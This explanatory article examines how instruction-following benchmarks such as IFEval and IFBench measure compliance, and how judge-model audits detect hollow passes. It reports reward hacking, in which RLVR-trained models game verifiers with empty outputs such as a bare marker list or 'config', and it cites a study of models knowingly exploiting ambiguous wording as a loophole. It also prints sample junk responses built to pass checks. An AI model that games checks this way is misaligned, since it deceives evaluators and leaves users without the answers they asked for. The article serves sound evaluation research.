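# Surface Mention Versus Genuine Compliance: Measuring Whether Language Models Obey Control Signals

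## What it means to obey a control signal

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, each time estimating what is likely to come next. A control signal is anything someone supplies to make a model's output differ in a specified way, such as an instruction, a word limit, a list of words to include, or a character to play. Developers and researchers want to know how often models obey these signals. The simplest way to find out is a surface check, which tests the words or form of an output but not its meaning, for example by counting words or searching for a required phrase. But a response can pass a surface check without doing what the person asked, or fail it despite doing so.

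Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, show a prompt asking for a list that defines four musical terms (preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads), with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. Three differently trained versions of a model answered it. One defined the terms in ordinary sentences without the markers. Another put "!?!?" before each term but defined none of them. The third put "!?!?" before each term and then defined it.

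A program that checks for the markers failed the plain definitions but passed both the bare list and the complete answer. A second language model, grading on a scale from 1 to 10, gave the plain definitions 5, the bare list 1 and the complete answer 6. The program's check alone therefore doesn't distinguish the worst of these answers from the best.

### Requests, constraints and other signals

Yoon and colleagues divide a message like this one into a request, the task the user wants done (here, defining the terms), and a constraint, a condition the answer must meet (here, the odd bullet points). A model can satisfy either without the other. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for models that carry out tasks with software tools, 30.6% of the failed attempts passed every check on the end result and the final reply, and failed only because the model broke an instruction along the way. *Task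 Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) separates the two abilities experimentally by giving each small model the same input twice, once with the usual instruction and once with an instruction to pursue a different, clearly defined objective. A model that gives the normally correct answer in the second case has ignored the instruction, however good it is at the task.

Surface checks work most easily for constraints and keywords (words that the output must contain). A persona is harder to check because no particular word or layout shows that a model has obeyed "answer as a patient tutor", and a model can say it is patient in the first line and be curt in the rest. Some instructions concern the procedure and leave nothing in the text to test. As *The Compliance Gap* (2026) points out, a word counter can check whether an answer has fewer than 400 words, but a model told to "read each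 file individually" may produce an answer that looks the same whether or not it did so.

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while generating text, to push the output toward a concept or trait. One way to do this is to add a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations. A steering vector is a control signal with no wording, so there is no literal instruction to compare with the output, only the effect the researcher intended.

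### Passing the check and meeting the intent

Genuine compliance means meeting the constraint and doing what the person who gave the signal wanted. A response can pass or fail the check whether or not it genuinely complies, so there are four combinations.

| | The response does what the person wanted | The response does not do what the person wanted |
|---|---|---|
| **Check passed** | Genuine compliance: four definitions, each after its marker | Hollow pass: four markers and four bare terms |
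| **Check failed** | False failure: the right closing sentence, but in bold type | True failure: definitions without the markers |

The plain definitions count as a true failure because the user asked for the markers and did not get them, even though the definitions are more useful to the reader than the bare list. In a false failure, the check itself is wrong. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an instruction to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". A model may end with exactly that sentence in bold, and the asterisks that encode the bold type then make a simple text match fail.

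If P is the share of responses that pass, H the share that are hollow passes and F the share that are false failures, the share that genuinely comply is P − H + F. Suppose 80 of 100 responses pass, 20 of them hollow, and 5 of the 20 failures are false. Then 65 comply. The two errors can also cancel. If 10 of the 80 passes were hollow and 10 of the failures were false, 80 responses would comply, the same as the pass rate, even though the check misjudged 20. Because the table counts each response as either complying or not, anyone who fills it in has to decide how good an answer must be to count as what the person wanted. The complete answer about musical terms, for example, earned only 6 out of 10.

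The program in the musical example is a verifier, which is code that returns pass or fail for one constraint. Constraint satisfaction is the share of constraints or prompts that the verifiers pass. The grader is a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output. Its rating of how well the output answers the request measures response quality. A verifier takes little compute and gives the same result every time. A judge model can take meaning into account, but it can make mistakes.

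Verifiers are also used in training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to a prompt, each answer receives a score, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and assigns the score. The bare list of musical terms came from a model that Yoon and colleagues had trained this way. The list is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to track.

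### Form as the point and form as a stand-in

How far a surface check can be trusted depends on why the person asked for the form. Sometimes the person needs the form itself. A developer who asks for JSON, a text format for structured data, usually has a program that will read it, and a missing bracket will stop that program. Running a JSON parser on the output applies the same test as the program will, so a judge isn't needed to assess the format. The parser doesn't check the rest of the request, since valid JSON can hold the wrong names and prices.

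In other cases, the requested form stands in for something else. Suppose a school committee with $2,000 asks a model to plan a concert and "mention the budget", meaning that the plan should take the budget into account. One plan reads, "With the budget in mind, hire the city theatre for $5,000." Another reads, "The theatre costs $5,000 and you have $2,000, so use the gym." A search for the word "budget" would pass the first plan, which the committee can't afford, and fail the second, which it can. Accepting more words would help a little, but such words are only a rough sign that a plan takes the budget into account, and a model can include them in a plan that doesn't.

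The concert plan falls short in a different way from the list of musical terms, which met the constraint but neglected the request. The plan may answer the request at length, with a venue, a programme and a date, but it meets the constraint only superficially. A judge that checks only whether it is a good concert plan could miss this.

The wording of a signal does not show whether the person wants an exact string or only its topic. Zhou and colleagues use "mention the keyword of AI at least 3 times" as an example of an instruction that a program can verify. Someone who wants a page to turn up in searches for "AI" needs the string itself, but a teacher who wants an essay to deal with AI would accept one that says "machine learning" throughout. A practical test is to imagine a response that serves the purpose in other words. If the person would still reject it, a surface check is the right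 way to measure compliance with that constraint.

### Whose intent counts

Obeying a signal means following the intent of whoever gave it, but often several parties have given one. A company that builds a product on a model writes instructions that its users never see, and the model's developer has set rules before either of them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* assigns an authority level to every instruction. Where instructions conflict, the model should follow the "letter and spirit" of the one with higher authority. A model that refuses to help build a bomb therefore disobeys the user but complies with OpenAI. Anthropic's intentions also shape its model before any user gives an instruction, because the company trains the model with *Claude's Constitution*, in which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values and behavior the company wants the model to have. An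 evaluator has to say whose signal is under test before calling a response a failure.

Even a single person's signal can be ambiguous. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) describes a test in which a model has a number of objects, a goal of keeping as many as possible, and an obligation to comply with the user's requests. The user asks for "some" of them, and handing over one object arguably complies. The researchers then ask the model, in a separate multiple-choice question, whether the user wants one object or more than one. If the model answers "more than one" but still hands over one, this is evidence of a hollow pass, in which the model understood the request but chose the reading that suited its other goal. Some models did this on some of the examples.

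Honest misreadings are a different problem. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) distinguishes misunderstanding what a speaker literally said from drawing the wrong inference about what the speaker meant. It argues that the two need different repairs, and that the second may require the model to revise its assumptions about the speaker. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, observe that models tend to settle on one reading without saying so. They train models to list the possible readings with an answer for each. The training rewards covering the valid readings when a request is ambiguous and penalizes spurious readings when it is clear. An evaluator can similarly write down the reasonable readings before looking at any output, then accept an answer that fits one of them. The list for the experiment with "some" would probably not include "one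 object".

### Surface measures before chat models

Surface measures are older than the models that people now instruct in plain language. In 2004 Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE, a set of scores for automatic summaries that compare the output with a reference text by a human writer. The basic version counts n-grams, runs of n consecutive words:

ROUGE-N = (n-grams in the reference that the output matches) ÷ (n-grams in the reference)

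Suppose the reference is "a man throws a frisbee and his dog catches it". The sentence "a dog throws a frisbee and his man catches it" matches all ten single words, for a score of 1.0, and five of the nine adjacent word pairs, for a score of 0.56. "The pet leaps for the disc its owner tossed" describes the right scene but scores zero on both measures.

*CommonGen* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) gives a model three to five everyday concepts, such as dog, frisbee, catch and throw, and asks for a sentence that uses them all to describe an ordinary scene. Coverage is the average percentage of the concepts that appear in the output, with inflected forms reduced to their base form. *NeuroLogic Decoding* (2020) defines the rule formally, counting a concept as covered if at least one of its word forms appears in the output. Coverage does not depend on how the words relate to one another, so one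 model's sentence for cow, horse, lasso and ride, "A cow rides a lasso on a horse", has full coverage.

Lin and colleagues also had five graduate students compare sentences from six models for plausibility, on 100 concept sets that all six had covered, so every sentence had already passed the keyword test. ConstLeven, a model built to include required words, had 94.51% coverage on the full test set, but its sentence came first only 3.2% of the time. GPT-2, with 79.09% coverage, came first 21.5% of the time. The best coverage by any model was 97.35%, close to the 99.33% for people. On SPICE, which compares the scenes sentences describe, the best model scored 28.86 and people scored 52.43. Despite ROUGE's weakness with paraphrase, its two-word version ordered the six models much as the students did, with a rank correlation of 0.88, against 0.94 for SPICE. This is some evidence that ROUGE can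 rank systems, but very little evidence that it can judge a single sentence.

*Constrained Text Generation with Global Guidance* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) soon made coverage a training target on the same task, using a reward that combined it with scores for fluency and common sense. Coverage rose significantly.

Other early work tried to control broader attributes, such as topic and sentiment. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model on text that always began with a code for its source. Given the opening "A knife", the model wrote a violent scene under the code for horror stories and praised a good tool under the code for product reviews. A made-up link to a news story about a US president meeting the British prime minister also worked as a code. Changing the year in the link from 2007 to 2014 to 2018 changed the president from Bush to Obama to Trump. The paper's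 evidence for control consisted of samples like these, and it did not measure how often the output matched the code. Samples can make control look more reliable than it is, and even these contain an error, since the article for September 2007 has Bush meeting Tony Blair, who had left office that June.

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, an early form of activation steering that controls a model's output during generation without retraining it. For topics, the control signal was a list of words. At each step, PPLM added up the probabilities the model gave to the listed words and shifted the model's activations to raise the sum, by an amount the user could set. Raising this sum alone soon produces unnatural text, so PPLM also kept the output close to what the unmodified model would write. Related words outside the list also became more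 likely, which suggests that the shift affected more than the targeted vocabulary. Human annotators judged 11.1% of samples from the unmodified model to be on topic, compared with 51.7% when PPLM steered the model and kept the best of several samples.

The same experiments measured sentiment with both an automatic classifier and human annotators. By the classifier's measure, PPLM was 78.8% accurate, and a version of GPT-2 that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to sound positive was 77.8% accurate (PPLM's figure also includes negative samples). But in side-by-side comparisons, annotators credited PPLM with the right sentiment 84.4% of the time and the GPT-2 version 13.3%.

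## Writing a rule-based check and knowing what a pass means

IFEval, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, uses only constraints that a program can verify, and later rule-based tests have kept much of its design. IFEval has 25 types of constraint in nine groups, including keywords, length, language, letter case and punctuation. Most types have a blank to fill in, such as the keyword or the number of words. Each of the 541 prompts combines a request with one or more constraints. One prompt asks for the builder, location and year of the first artificial ice rink in fewer than 487 words. The verifier tests only the word limit, so "I don't know" would pass.

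Zhou and colleagues built the prompts in four steps. They first added one to three randomly chosen constraints to each request, such as "write an essay". Some combinations can conflict, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words, so they used a language model to find and remove illogical ones. They then used it to rephrase the remaining prompts, because if every prompt used the same wording, a tested model that had learned only that wording would appear to follow the instruction. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

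There are two ways to turn the verifiers' verdicts into a score:

Prompt-level accuracy = (prompts whose constraints all pass) ÷ (all prompts)

Instruction-level accuracy = (constraints that pass) ÷ (all constraints)

Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, the UK government's version of the benchmark, gives a sample prompt with three constraints. The prompt asks for a summary of the Wikipedia page on Raymond III of Tripoli with at least 300 words, no commas and at least three highlighted sections. Suppose a small test consists of this prompt, another with two constraints and a third with one.

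| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Count of Tripoli (3 constraints) | 2 pass | 0 pass |
| Second prompt (2 constraints) | 1 passes | 2 pass |
| Third prompt (1 constraint) | 1 passes | 1 passes |
| **Instruction-level accuracy** | 4 of 6, or 67% | 3 of 6, or 50% |
| **Prompt-level accuracy** | 1 of 3, or 33% | 2 of 3, or 67% |

Model A scores higher on one measure and Model B on the other. Prompt-level accuracy is more useful to a developer whose software rejects any response with an error, and instruction-level accuracy to someone who will correct small errors by hand.

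### What the verifiers accept

Suppose a tenant asks a model for a letter to a landlord about broken heating, and adds five constraints of the kinds in IFEval. For each constraint, it is easy to write a useless response that passes.

| Constraint | What the program does | A useless response that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Include the keywords "landlord" and "heating" | Searches for each word | `landlord heating` |
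| Use the word "repair" at least 3 times | Counts the word, ignoring capitals | `repair repair repair` |
| Give a title in double angular brackets | Searches for text between the brackets, on one line | `<<Title>>` |
| Include at least 3 placeholders in square brackets | Counts the bracketed pieces of text | `[a] [b] [c]` |
| Use exactly 3 bullet points | Counts the lines that start with an asterisk or a hyphen | `* a`, `* b` and `* c` on separate lines |

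A single response can pass all five:

```
<<Letter>>
* landlord heating [name]
* repair repair repair [date]
* [address]
```

The programmers who wrote the verifiers tested them with similar strings. Google Research published these tests, which check that each verifier returns the expected result for short responses. The response "keyword, Keyword, KEYWORD" passes a constraint to use the keyword at least three times. Two sections containing only "[content of section 1]" and "[content of section 2]" pass a constraint to write two sections. These examples show that a response can pass a check without being a good answer. Such strings are normal in software testing, and the programmers weren't claiming that they were good answers.

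One test requires a response to end with "This is the end." A response that finishes "I am required to say that this is the end" passes because it has the right words in the right place, even though it only reports the instruction.

### Strict and loose scoring

Verifiers also reject responses that do what the person wanted. The closing sentence in bold type is one example. Another would be a letter with exactly three bullet points, signed "- Maria" on the last line. The program would count the hyphen before her name as a fourth bullet and reject the letter.

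To reduce such errors, Zhou and colleagues calculate a second score. The strict score uses the response as the model wrote it. The loose score uses eight versions of the response, and a constraint passes if any version passes:

loose(response, constraint) = true if the verifier returns true for at least one of the eight versions

The versions come from three edits, which remove the asterisks that encode bold and italic type, the first line (which may be an introduction like "Sure, here it is:"), and the last line (which may be "Hope it helps."). Applying or not applying each edit gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, including the original. Removing the asterisks lets the sentence about cake pass, and removing the last line does the same for Maria's letter.

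The same edits can make a bad response pass. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a response that is over a word limit but may meet it once the first line is removed. Google Research's scoring script splits lines only at line breaks, so a whole paragraph usually counts as one line. A 480-word response can therefore pass the loose check for a 400-word limit if its opening paragraph has 100 words. A response of just five bullet points passes the loose check for "exactly three", because removing the first and last lines leaves three.

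The script also checks each constraint separately, so two constraints can pass on different versions of the response. Suppose a prompt asks for a title in double angular brackets and no commas, and the response starts with the line `<<Paris, City of Light>>` and has no other commas. The title check passes on the original response, and the comma check passes on the version without the first line. The script counts the prompt as followed even though no single version meets both constraints.

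Two levels and two degrees of strictness give four accuracies, and Zhou and colleagues reported all four for GPT-4 and PaLM 2 S, a small Google model.

| | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 S |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level, strict | 76.89% | 43.07% |
| Prompt-level, loose | 79.30% | 46.95% |
| Instruction-level, strict | 83.57% | 55.76% |
| Instruction-level, loose | 85.37% | 59.11% |

GPT-4 passed 416 of 541 prompts by the strict score and 429 by the loose one. The two scores differ on only 13 prompts for GPT-4 and 21 for PaLM 2 S. An evaluator could read those responses in an hour and decide whether each one deserved to pass after the edits. This would not find responses that both scores get wrong.

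The number people often quote as "the IFEval score" can be calculated in different ways. Inspect Evals averages the four accuracies, which would give GPT-4 81.3%. EvalScope's *IFEval*, part of another evaluation toolkit, uses prompt-level strict accuracy as the main figure, which would give the same answers 76.9%. Inspect Evals also groups constraints by prompt when it calculates the margin of error for the instruction-level scores. Constraints in the same prompt share a single response, so counting each as a separate observation could make the score look more precise than it is.

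Naming the accuracy may not be enough to make scores comparable. *Jais 2* (2026), the Jais Team's report on a family of models built mainly for Arabic, gives two sets of English IFEval results. In the first, the smaller Jais 2 model has a strict prompt-level score of 63.14%, and a rival, Command R7B Arabic, has 75.88%. In the second, where the column is labeled only "IFEval", Jais 2 scores 80.82% and the rival 44.00%. The choice of accuracy can't explain the rival's lower score, because its strict scores in the first set were 75.88% and 80.84%, and a loose score is never lower than the strict one. Some other difference between the two runs must have reversed the ranking.

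### Constraints the models have not practised

By 2025 many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only two billion parameters. The models could have become good at following constraints in general, or they could have learned only the 25 types in IFEval. To find out, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) introduced IFBench, which has 58 new constraints, in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. They collected some constraints from people who use language models, wrote others to cover basic skills, and kept those that a Python program could easily check.

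The constraints fall into seven categories: count, ratio, words, sentence, format, custom and copy. One constraint requires two statements for every question, another requires an emoji at the end of every sentence, and a third requires a list with a marker other than bullet points, like the "!?!?" in the prompt about musical terms. IFBench's 300 prompts add the constraints to requests that real users typed to a chatbot. The requests came from an unreleased part of a public collection, so models were unlikely to have seen them in training. People then checked that each constraint made sense with its request.

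IFBench has two settings. In the single-turn setting, the user gives the request and the constraints together. In the multi-turn setting, the conversation already contains a request and an answer, and the user asks the model to rewrite that answer to meet a constraint.

Pyatkin and colleagues found much lower scores on the new constraints.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 82.4% | 28.9% |
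| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7% | 31.3% |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7% | 16.7% |

GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the leading models, also scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval, meaning that they learned its particular constraints rather than the general skill. The drop alone doesn't prove this, because the researchers deliberately included challenging constraints. Keeping a two-to-one ratio of statements to questions, for example, is harder than leaving out commas, even for a model trained on neither.

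Another of their experiments gives cleaner evidence because it varies only the training and keeps the test the same. They trained copies of a model on IFEval's constraint types but varied the numbers that filled the blanks. For "at most N sentences", for example, one copy was trained on values of N from 20 to 40 and tested on values from 1 to 20. It consistently scored lower than a copy trained on the test range. A third copy, trained on a wider range that included the test values, did about as well as the second, and often better. So even when a model has been trained on a constraint, part of what it learns can be specific to the numbers used in training.

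Verifiers for less familiar constraints can also make less familiar errors. Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench* shows sample responses from a run that passed 28.1% of 294 prompts. One prompt asks for quotations nested at least three levels deep, alternating between double and single marks. The response passed with only two levels, a phrase in single marks inside a sentence in double marks. The program probably read the apostrophes in words like "it's" and "one's" as opening quotation marks. The response is a hollow pass even if the instruction is read narrowly, as a request about form alone.

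Another prompt in the same run asks a question about a corrupt society and sets exact counts for five words, including five uses of "labyrinth". The response contains "labyrinth within labyrinth" five times in a row and uses the word three more times later, for a total of thirteen. It failed because some of its counts were wrong, and the padding did not affect the result. A similar meaningless string with exactly five uses of "labyrinth" would have met that part of the constraint.

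### Where the scores stand now

Models have since improved. In November 2026, Grok 4.3 ranked first on the *IFBench Benchmark* page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, with 83.3%. Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 followed with 82.9% each. Artificial Analysis asks each of 294 questions five times because a model's answers may vary. The gap of 0.4 percentage points is about one question, so the three models are effectively tied.

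In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from its Intelligence Index, a combined score for general ability, because the benchmark no longer separated the best models well enough. It still runs IFBench on new models and publishes the results separately. A high IFBench score doesn't imply that a model is among the most capable overall. At the time of the change, MiniMax-M3 scored 44 on the index and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56.

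The rise from below 50% to 83% may mean that models have become better at following constraints they haven't practised, or that developers have trained them on these constraints or similar ones. The 58 constraints have been public since 2025, and Pyatkin and colleagues released another 29, with verifiers, for training. The benchmark score can't distinguish between these explanations, so an evaluator would need new constraints to test for general skill again.

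Developers have kept reporting IFEval scores. Pyatkin and colleagues noted in 2025 that most models came with one, and that many technical reports had a section on how developers had improved their model's ability to follow precise instructions. *Jais 2* uses the original benchmark and an Arabic version made by the Jais 2 developers.

### Why use rules, and how to repair them cheaply

A useless response can easily pass a verifier, but Zhou and colleagues chose verifiers because the alternatives also had problems. Human graders are slow and expensive, and they don't always agree. A judge model's grades are only as good as its understanding, and an instruction like "write with a funny tone" leaves the standard unclear for any grader.

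A verifier needs little compute and is also consistent, so two laboratories can compare their results if they use the same code and settings. It can't score longer answers or a familiar style higher unless someone writes that preference into the rule. Anyone who reads the program for nested quotations can see how it treats apostrophes and correct it, whereas a judge model's error may have no such visible cause. When the requirement concerns only form, as with a 400-word limit on an application form, a correct word count is enough to show whether a response complies.

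Rule-based checks cover only a narrow range of instructions. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many everyday constraints have no answer that a program can easily verify, and that limiting the test to those that do can make it seem contrived.

Some weaknesses are easy to fix. Google Research's code already fails blank responses, which would otherwise pass any ban on commas or on particular words. It also fails empty titles, and identical responses when the prompt asks for two different ones. An evaluator can add similar rules after reading a few dozen passing responses and noting how the useless ones passed. For the word counts in the "labyrinth" prompt, a rule could fail any response that repeats the same three words several times in a row.

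The evaluation in *Jais 2* has a broader rule that includes implicit instructions to respond in the language of the prompt, make sense and avoid excessive repetition. A response that violates any of these scores zero, however many explicit constraints it meets. Simple programs can detect the language of a text and count repeated phrases. It is harder to write a rule for whether a text makes sense, and an evaluator who uses a judge model for that part loses some of the consistency that verifiers offer.

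The rule can matter a lot when a model is working in its weaker language. Falcon-H1-7B had the best English score of the smaller models in *Jais 2*, at 77.06% (prompt-level, strict), but scored 31.93% on the Arabic version. The Arabic benchmark also has constraints that English lacks, such as those on vowel marks, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. But under this rule, a model that lapses into English gets no credit for the constraints it meets, and the combined score doesn't distinguish that failure from breaking a constraint. Reporting how many responses the rule set to zero would separate the two.

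A rule like this removes gibberish, but not a fluent response that ignores the request. The bare list of musical terms would still pass, because it is in the right language, makes sense and repeats nothing except its markers.

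## Checking whether passing responses answer the request

To catch responses like the bare list, an evaluator can run an audit in which a judge model rates each response as an answer to the request. The audit needs two responses from the tested model for each prompt:

1. Give the model the request and the constraint together, and run the verifier on its response.
2. Show the judge that response and the request, but not the constraint, and ask how well the response answers the request.
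3. Give the model the request alone in a new conversation, and have the judge rate the new response in the same way.
4. Compare the two ratings.

Quality drop = (rating without the constraint) − (rating with the constraint)

Without step 3, a low rating could mean that the request is too hard for the model. The verdict and the two ratings together suggest what happened.

| Verifier | Rating with the constraint | Rating without it | Likely explanation |
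|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | High | High | Genuine compliance |
| Pass | Low | High | Possible hollow pass |
| Pass | Low | Low | The model can't answer the request well anyway |
| Fail | High | High | The model answered but missed or ignored the constraint |

An evaluator should keep the verdict and ratings for each response together, because averages can hide hollow passes. Suppose a model passes 6 of 10 prompts, and its responses have an average rating of 5. The passes might average 3 and the failures 8, in which case many of the passes are probably hollow. But the passes might instead average 7 and the failures 2, in which case probably few of them are.

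Some prompts don't suit the audit. One IFBench prompt is "Count from 10 to 50 but only print multiples of 7", which has no separate constraint to remove. IFBench also has a constraint that requires the model to repeat the request with its first word changed and includes the instruction "do not answer the actual request". A response that obeys will correctly get a low rating as an answer, but it isn't a hollow pass.

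### What the audit found in leading models

Yoon and colleagues ran this audit on leading models with IFBench, using the prompt-level loose score to measure constraint satisfaction. Three judge models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated each response with a whole number from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The judges come from three companies, so the result depends less on one model's preferences, but all three had the same grading instructions.

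Models with higher constraint satisfaction tended to have lower response quality. Every model that the researchers tested without the constraints got high ratings, so these models weren't worse at answering the requests. Adding the constraints lowered all their ratings, and the models with the highest constraint satisfaction had the largest drops.

For example, the model DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a substantial explanation in response to a request with no constraint, and the judges gave the explanation an average of 9.33. When the researchers added an instruction to include exactly five numbers, the model's whole reply was "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The verifier passed this reply, but the judges gave it an average of 2.00.

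All three judges' ratings must have fallen by at least 4 points. Three whole-number ratings that average 9.33 add up to 28, so none can be below 8. Three that average 2.00 add up to 6, so none can be above 4. But the researchers chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often the model replies like this.

A reader would not see the problem from the IFBench score alone. Artificial Analysis publishes each model's score, cost, speed and token use (tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes), but not a rating of its answers. Yoon and colleagues note that several developers also report only the constraint score in their technical reports.

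Pyatkin and colleagues found an earlier sign of the problem when they introduced IFBench. They took responses from four released models and had GPT-4.1 rate how well each one answered the prompt without its constraint. They then correlated each model's ratings with the verifiers' pass/fail results. Tülu 3 70B had the most positive correlation and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct the most negative, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a Gemini model in between. A negative correlation means the responses that passed tended to have lower ratings, and the researchers concluded that Qwen2.5 tends to prioritize the constraint over the request.

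This evidence is weaker than the later audit's. Pyatkin and colleagues gave no coefficients, so the correlations could be strong or slight. They also didn't compare these ratings with ratings for the same requests without constraints. If a model passed more often on requests it answers badly anyway, its correlation would be negative even if the constraints did no harm.

### When the constraint itself lowers the rating

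A drop in quality doesn't always mean the model did something wrong, because some constraints make any answer worse. Pyatkin and colleagues give the examples of a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet, and a tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice. They checked samples by hand to avoid prompts where a model couldn't satisfy both the request and the constraint. This makes impossible prompts less likely, but the best alphabetical summary may still be much worse than an ordinary one.

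Forced trade-offs could also produce the pattern that Yoon and colleagues found across models. Suppose that meeting a constraint always lowers a response's rating by 2 points and ignoring it doesn't change the rating. A model that meets 80% of the constraints would lose 1.6 points on average, and a model that meets 40% would lose 0.8. The model that meets more constraints would have the larger drop, even if neither model ever gave a worse answer than the constraint required. To rule out this explanation, an evaluator has to compare responses that passed the same constraint.

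The grading instructions could add to the drop. Yoon and colleagues reused the instructions from Pyatkin and colleagues, which list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity as factors for the judge to consider. A user who sets a limit of 60 words has chosen to give up some depth, but a judge that doesn't know about the limit may lower the rating because the response lacks depth. One IFBench constraint requires French words at regular intervals, which would look like mistakes to a judge that doesn't see the constraint.

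One way to test for this is to repeat step 2 with the constraint visible to the judge and tell it not to penalize anything the constraint requires. If a response's rating rises from 4 to 7, much of the original drop came from the judge not knowing about the constraint. If a response rated 2 stays at 2, it probably has a more serious problem. The judge can make other errors, so people should check a sample of its ratings.

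The constraints are also contrived, which makes genuine compliance hard to define. People rarely need exactly five numbers in an explanation, so an evaluator can't use the constraint's purpose to choose between two responses that meet it. But whatever the numbers were for, DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't give the requested explanation.

The constraint didn't force that reply, because it limits how many numbers a response contains but not its length. An explanation of several paragraphs could have met it. Depth doesn't justify the reply either, because the reply contains no explanation.

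In another example from Yoon and colleagues, a good answer can meet the constraint. The prompt is a request to explain what a Python function does without repeating any word more than five times. This forces the model to be brief, because a long explanation would use "the" too many times. One version of the model gave a three-sentence explanation, which passed and scored 7 out of 10. Another version, trained with RLVR, replied only "config", which also passed but scored 1 out of 10.

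### Measuring how much of the loss was avoidable

The Python example suggests a further comparison. For each prompt, an evaluator can look for the best response that passes the verifier, and use its rating to split the quality drop into two parts:

Quality drop = (rating without the constraint − best passing rating) + (best passing rating − rating with the constraint)

If the ratings are accurate, the constraint forced at most the first part of the drop, and the model could have avoided at least the second. There may be a better passing response that no one has found, and finding it would show that more of the drop was avoidable.

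Suppose someone edits DeepSeek V4 Pro's original explanation to contain exactly five numbers, and the judges give the edited version 8.33. The constraint would then account for at most 1.00 of the 7.33-point drop, and the model could have avoided at least 6.33 points.

Passing responses can come from other models, from people, or from asking the same model to revise its unconstrained answer. IFBench's multi-turn setting already asks for such revisions, but it scores only whether they meet the constraint. The highest of several ratings may be partly luck, so the evaluator should have the judge rate the best response again before using its rating.

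Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, start with a good passing response, so they don't have to search for one. They first give a model tasks without constraints and keep only those it solves. They then turn features of each successful answer into five constraints, covering length, keywords, style, method and structure. If the answer has six sentences, for example, the new prompt might ask for six sentences. The model's original answer already meets these constraints, so they can't force the model to fail the task.

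SustainScore = (tasks the model still solves with the constraints) ÷ (tasks it solved without them)

The researchers checked 200 of the constraints by hand, and 195 matched the original answer. They tested 21 models on math problems, questions that require combining several facts, and programming tasks. The table shows SustainScore for four of the models, along with their instruction-level accuracy on IFEval.

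| Model | IFEval | Math | Questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.5% | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 92.5% | 94.8% | 77.4% | 90.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.9% | 94.3% | 83.6% | 50.8% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 90.5% | 89.9% | 66.5% | 38.2% |

The IFEval scores are within three points of each other, but the programming scores range from 38.2% to 92.6%. A model's IFEval score is therefore of little use for predicting whether it can still solve a task when the prompt also has constraints.

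Two other causes make the loss look larger than it is. The first is that any change to a prompt can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Qi and colleagues measured this with six models by rewording the math problems to match the length of the constrained prompts, without adding constraints. The models still solved 92.6% to 97.9% of the problems. Each model scored between 3 and 8 points lower with the constraints than with the rewording. For Qwen2.5-14B, rewording alone accounts for 6.8 of the 9.7 points lost.

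The second cause is how the researchers score the tasks. They read 50 responses that the automatic scoring had failed and found that some had the right solution but left out the units or used the wrong format. In others, the reasoning itself was wrong. So SustainScore, like any other surface check, can count correct answers as failures, and a judge that compares the meaning of the answers would remove some of these errors.

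Another of their experiments comes closer to counting responses that pass without answering the request. The researchers gave eight models math problems with between 1 and 16 required keywords, again taken from the models' own successful answers. On average, the models satisfied over 94% of the keyword constraints but solved only 84% of the problems. If the 94% is a share of responses, at least 10% of the responses had the keywords and a wrong solution, even if every correct solution passed. The keywords may not have caused all of these errors, since rewording could also have produced some of them.

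Telling the models to put the correct solution first and the constraints second did not solve the problem. With that instruction, the six models in the rewording test scored within about three points of their original constrained scores.

### Answering first and formatting afterwards

Letting the model answer freely and then asking it to put the answer into the required form can also show whether a loss was avoidable. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested this in 72 comparisons, covering six models with downloadable weights, three reasoning tests and four formats, including JSON. Formatting afterwards gave significantly higher accuracy than answering directly in the format in 42 comparisons, and significantly lower accuracy in two. In those 42 cases, the model could give better answers in the same format, so the format didn't force the loss.

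They also tested writing, which is closer to the open-ended requests in IFBench. Qwen3-8B scored 51.5% when it wrote freely, according to a judge model. Its score fell by 13.7 points when it wrote directly in LaTeX, a typesetting language, but by only 6.1 points when it wrote freely first and then converted the text to LaTeX.

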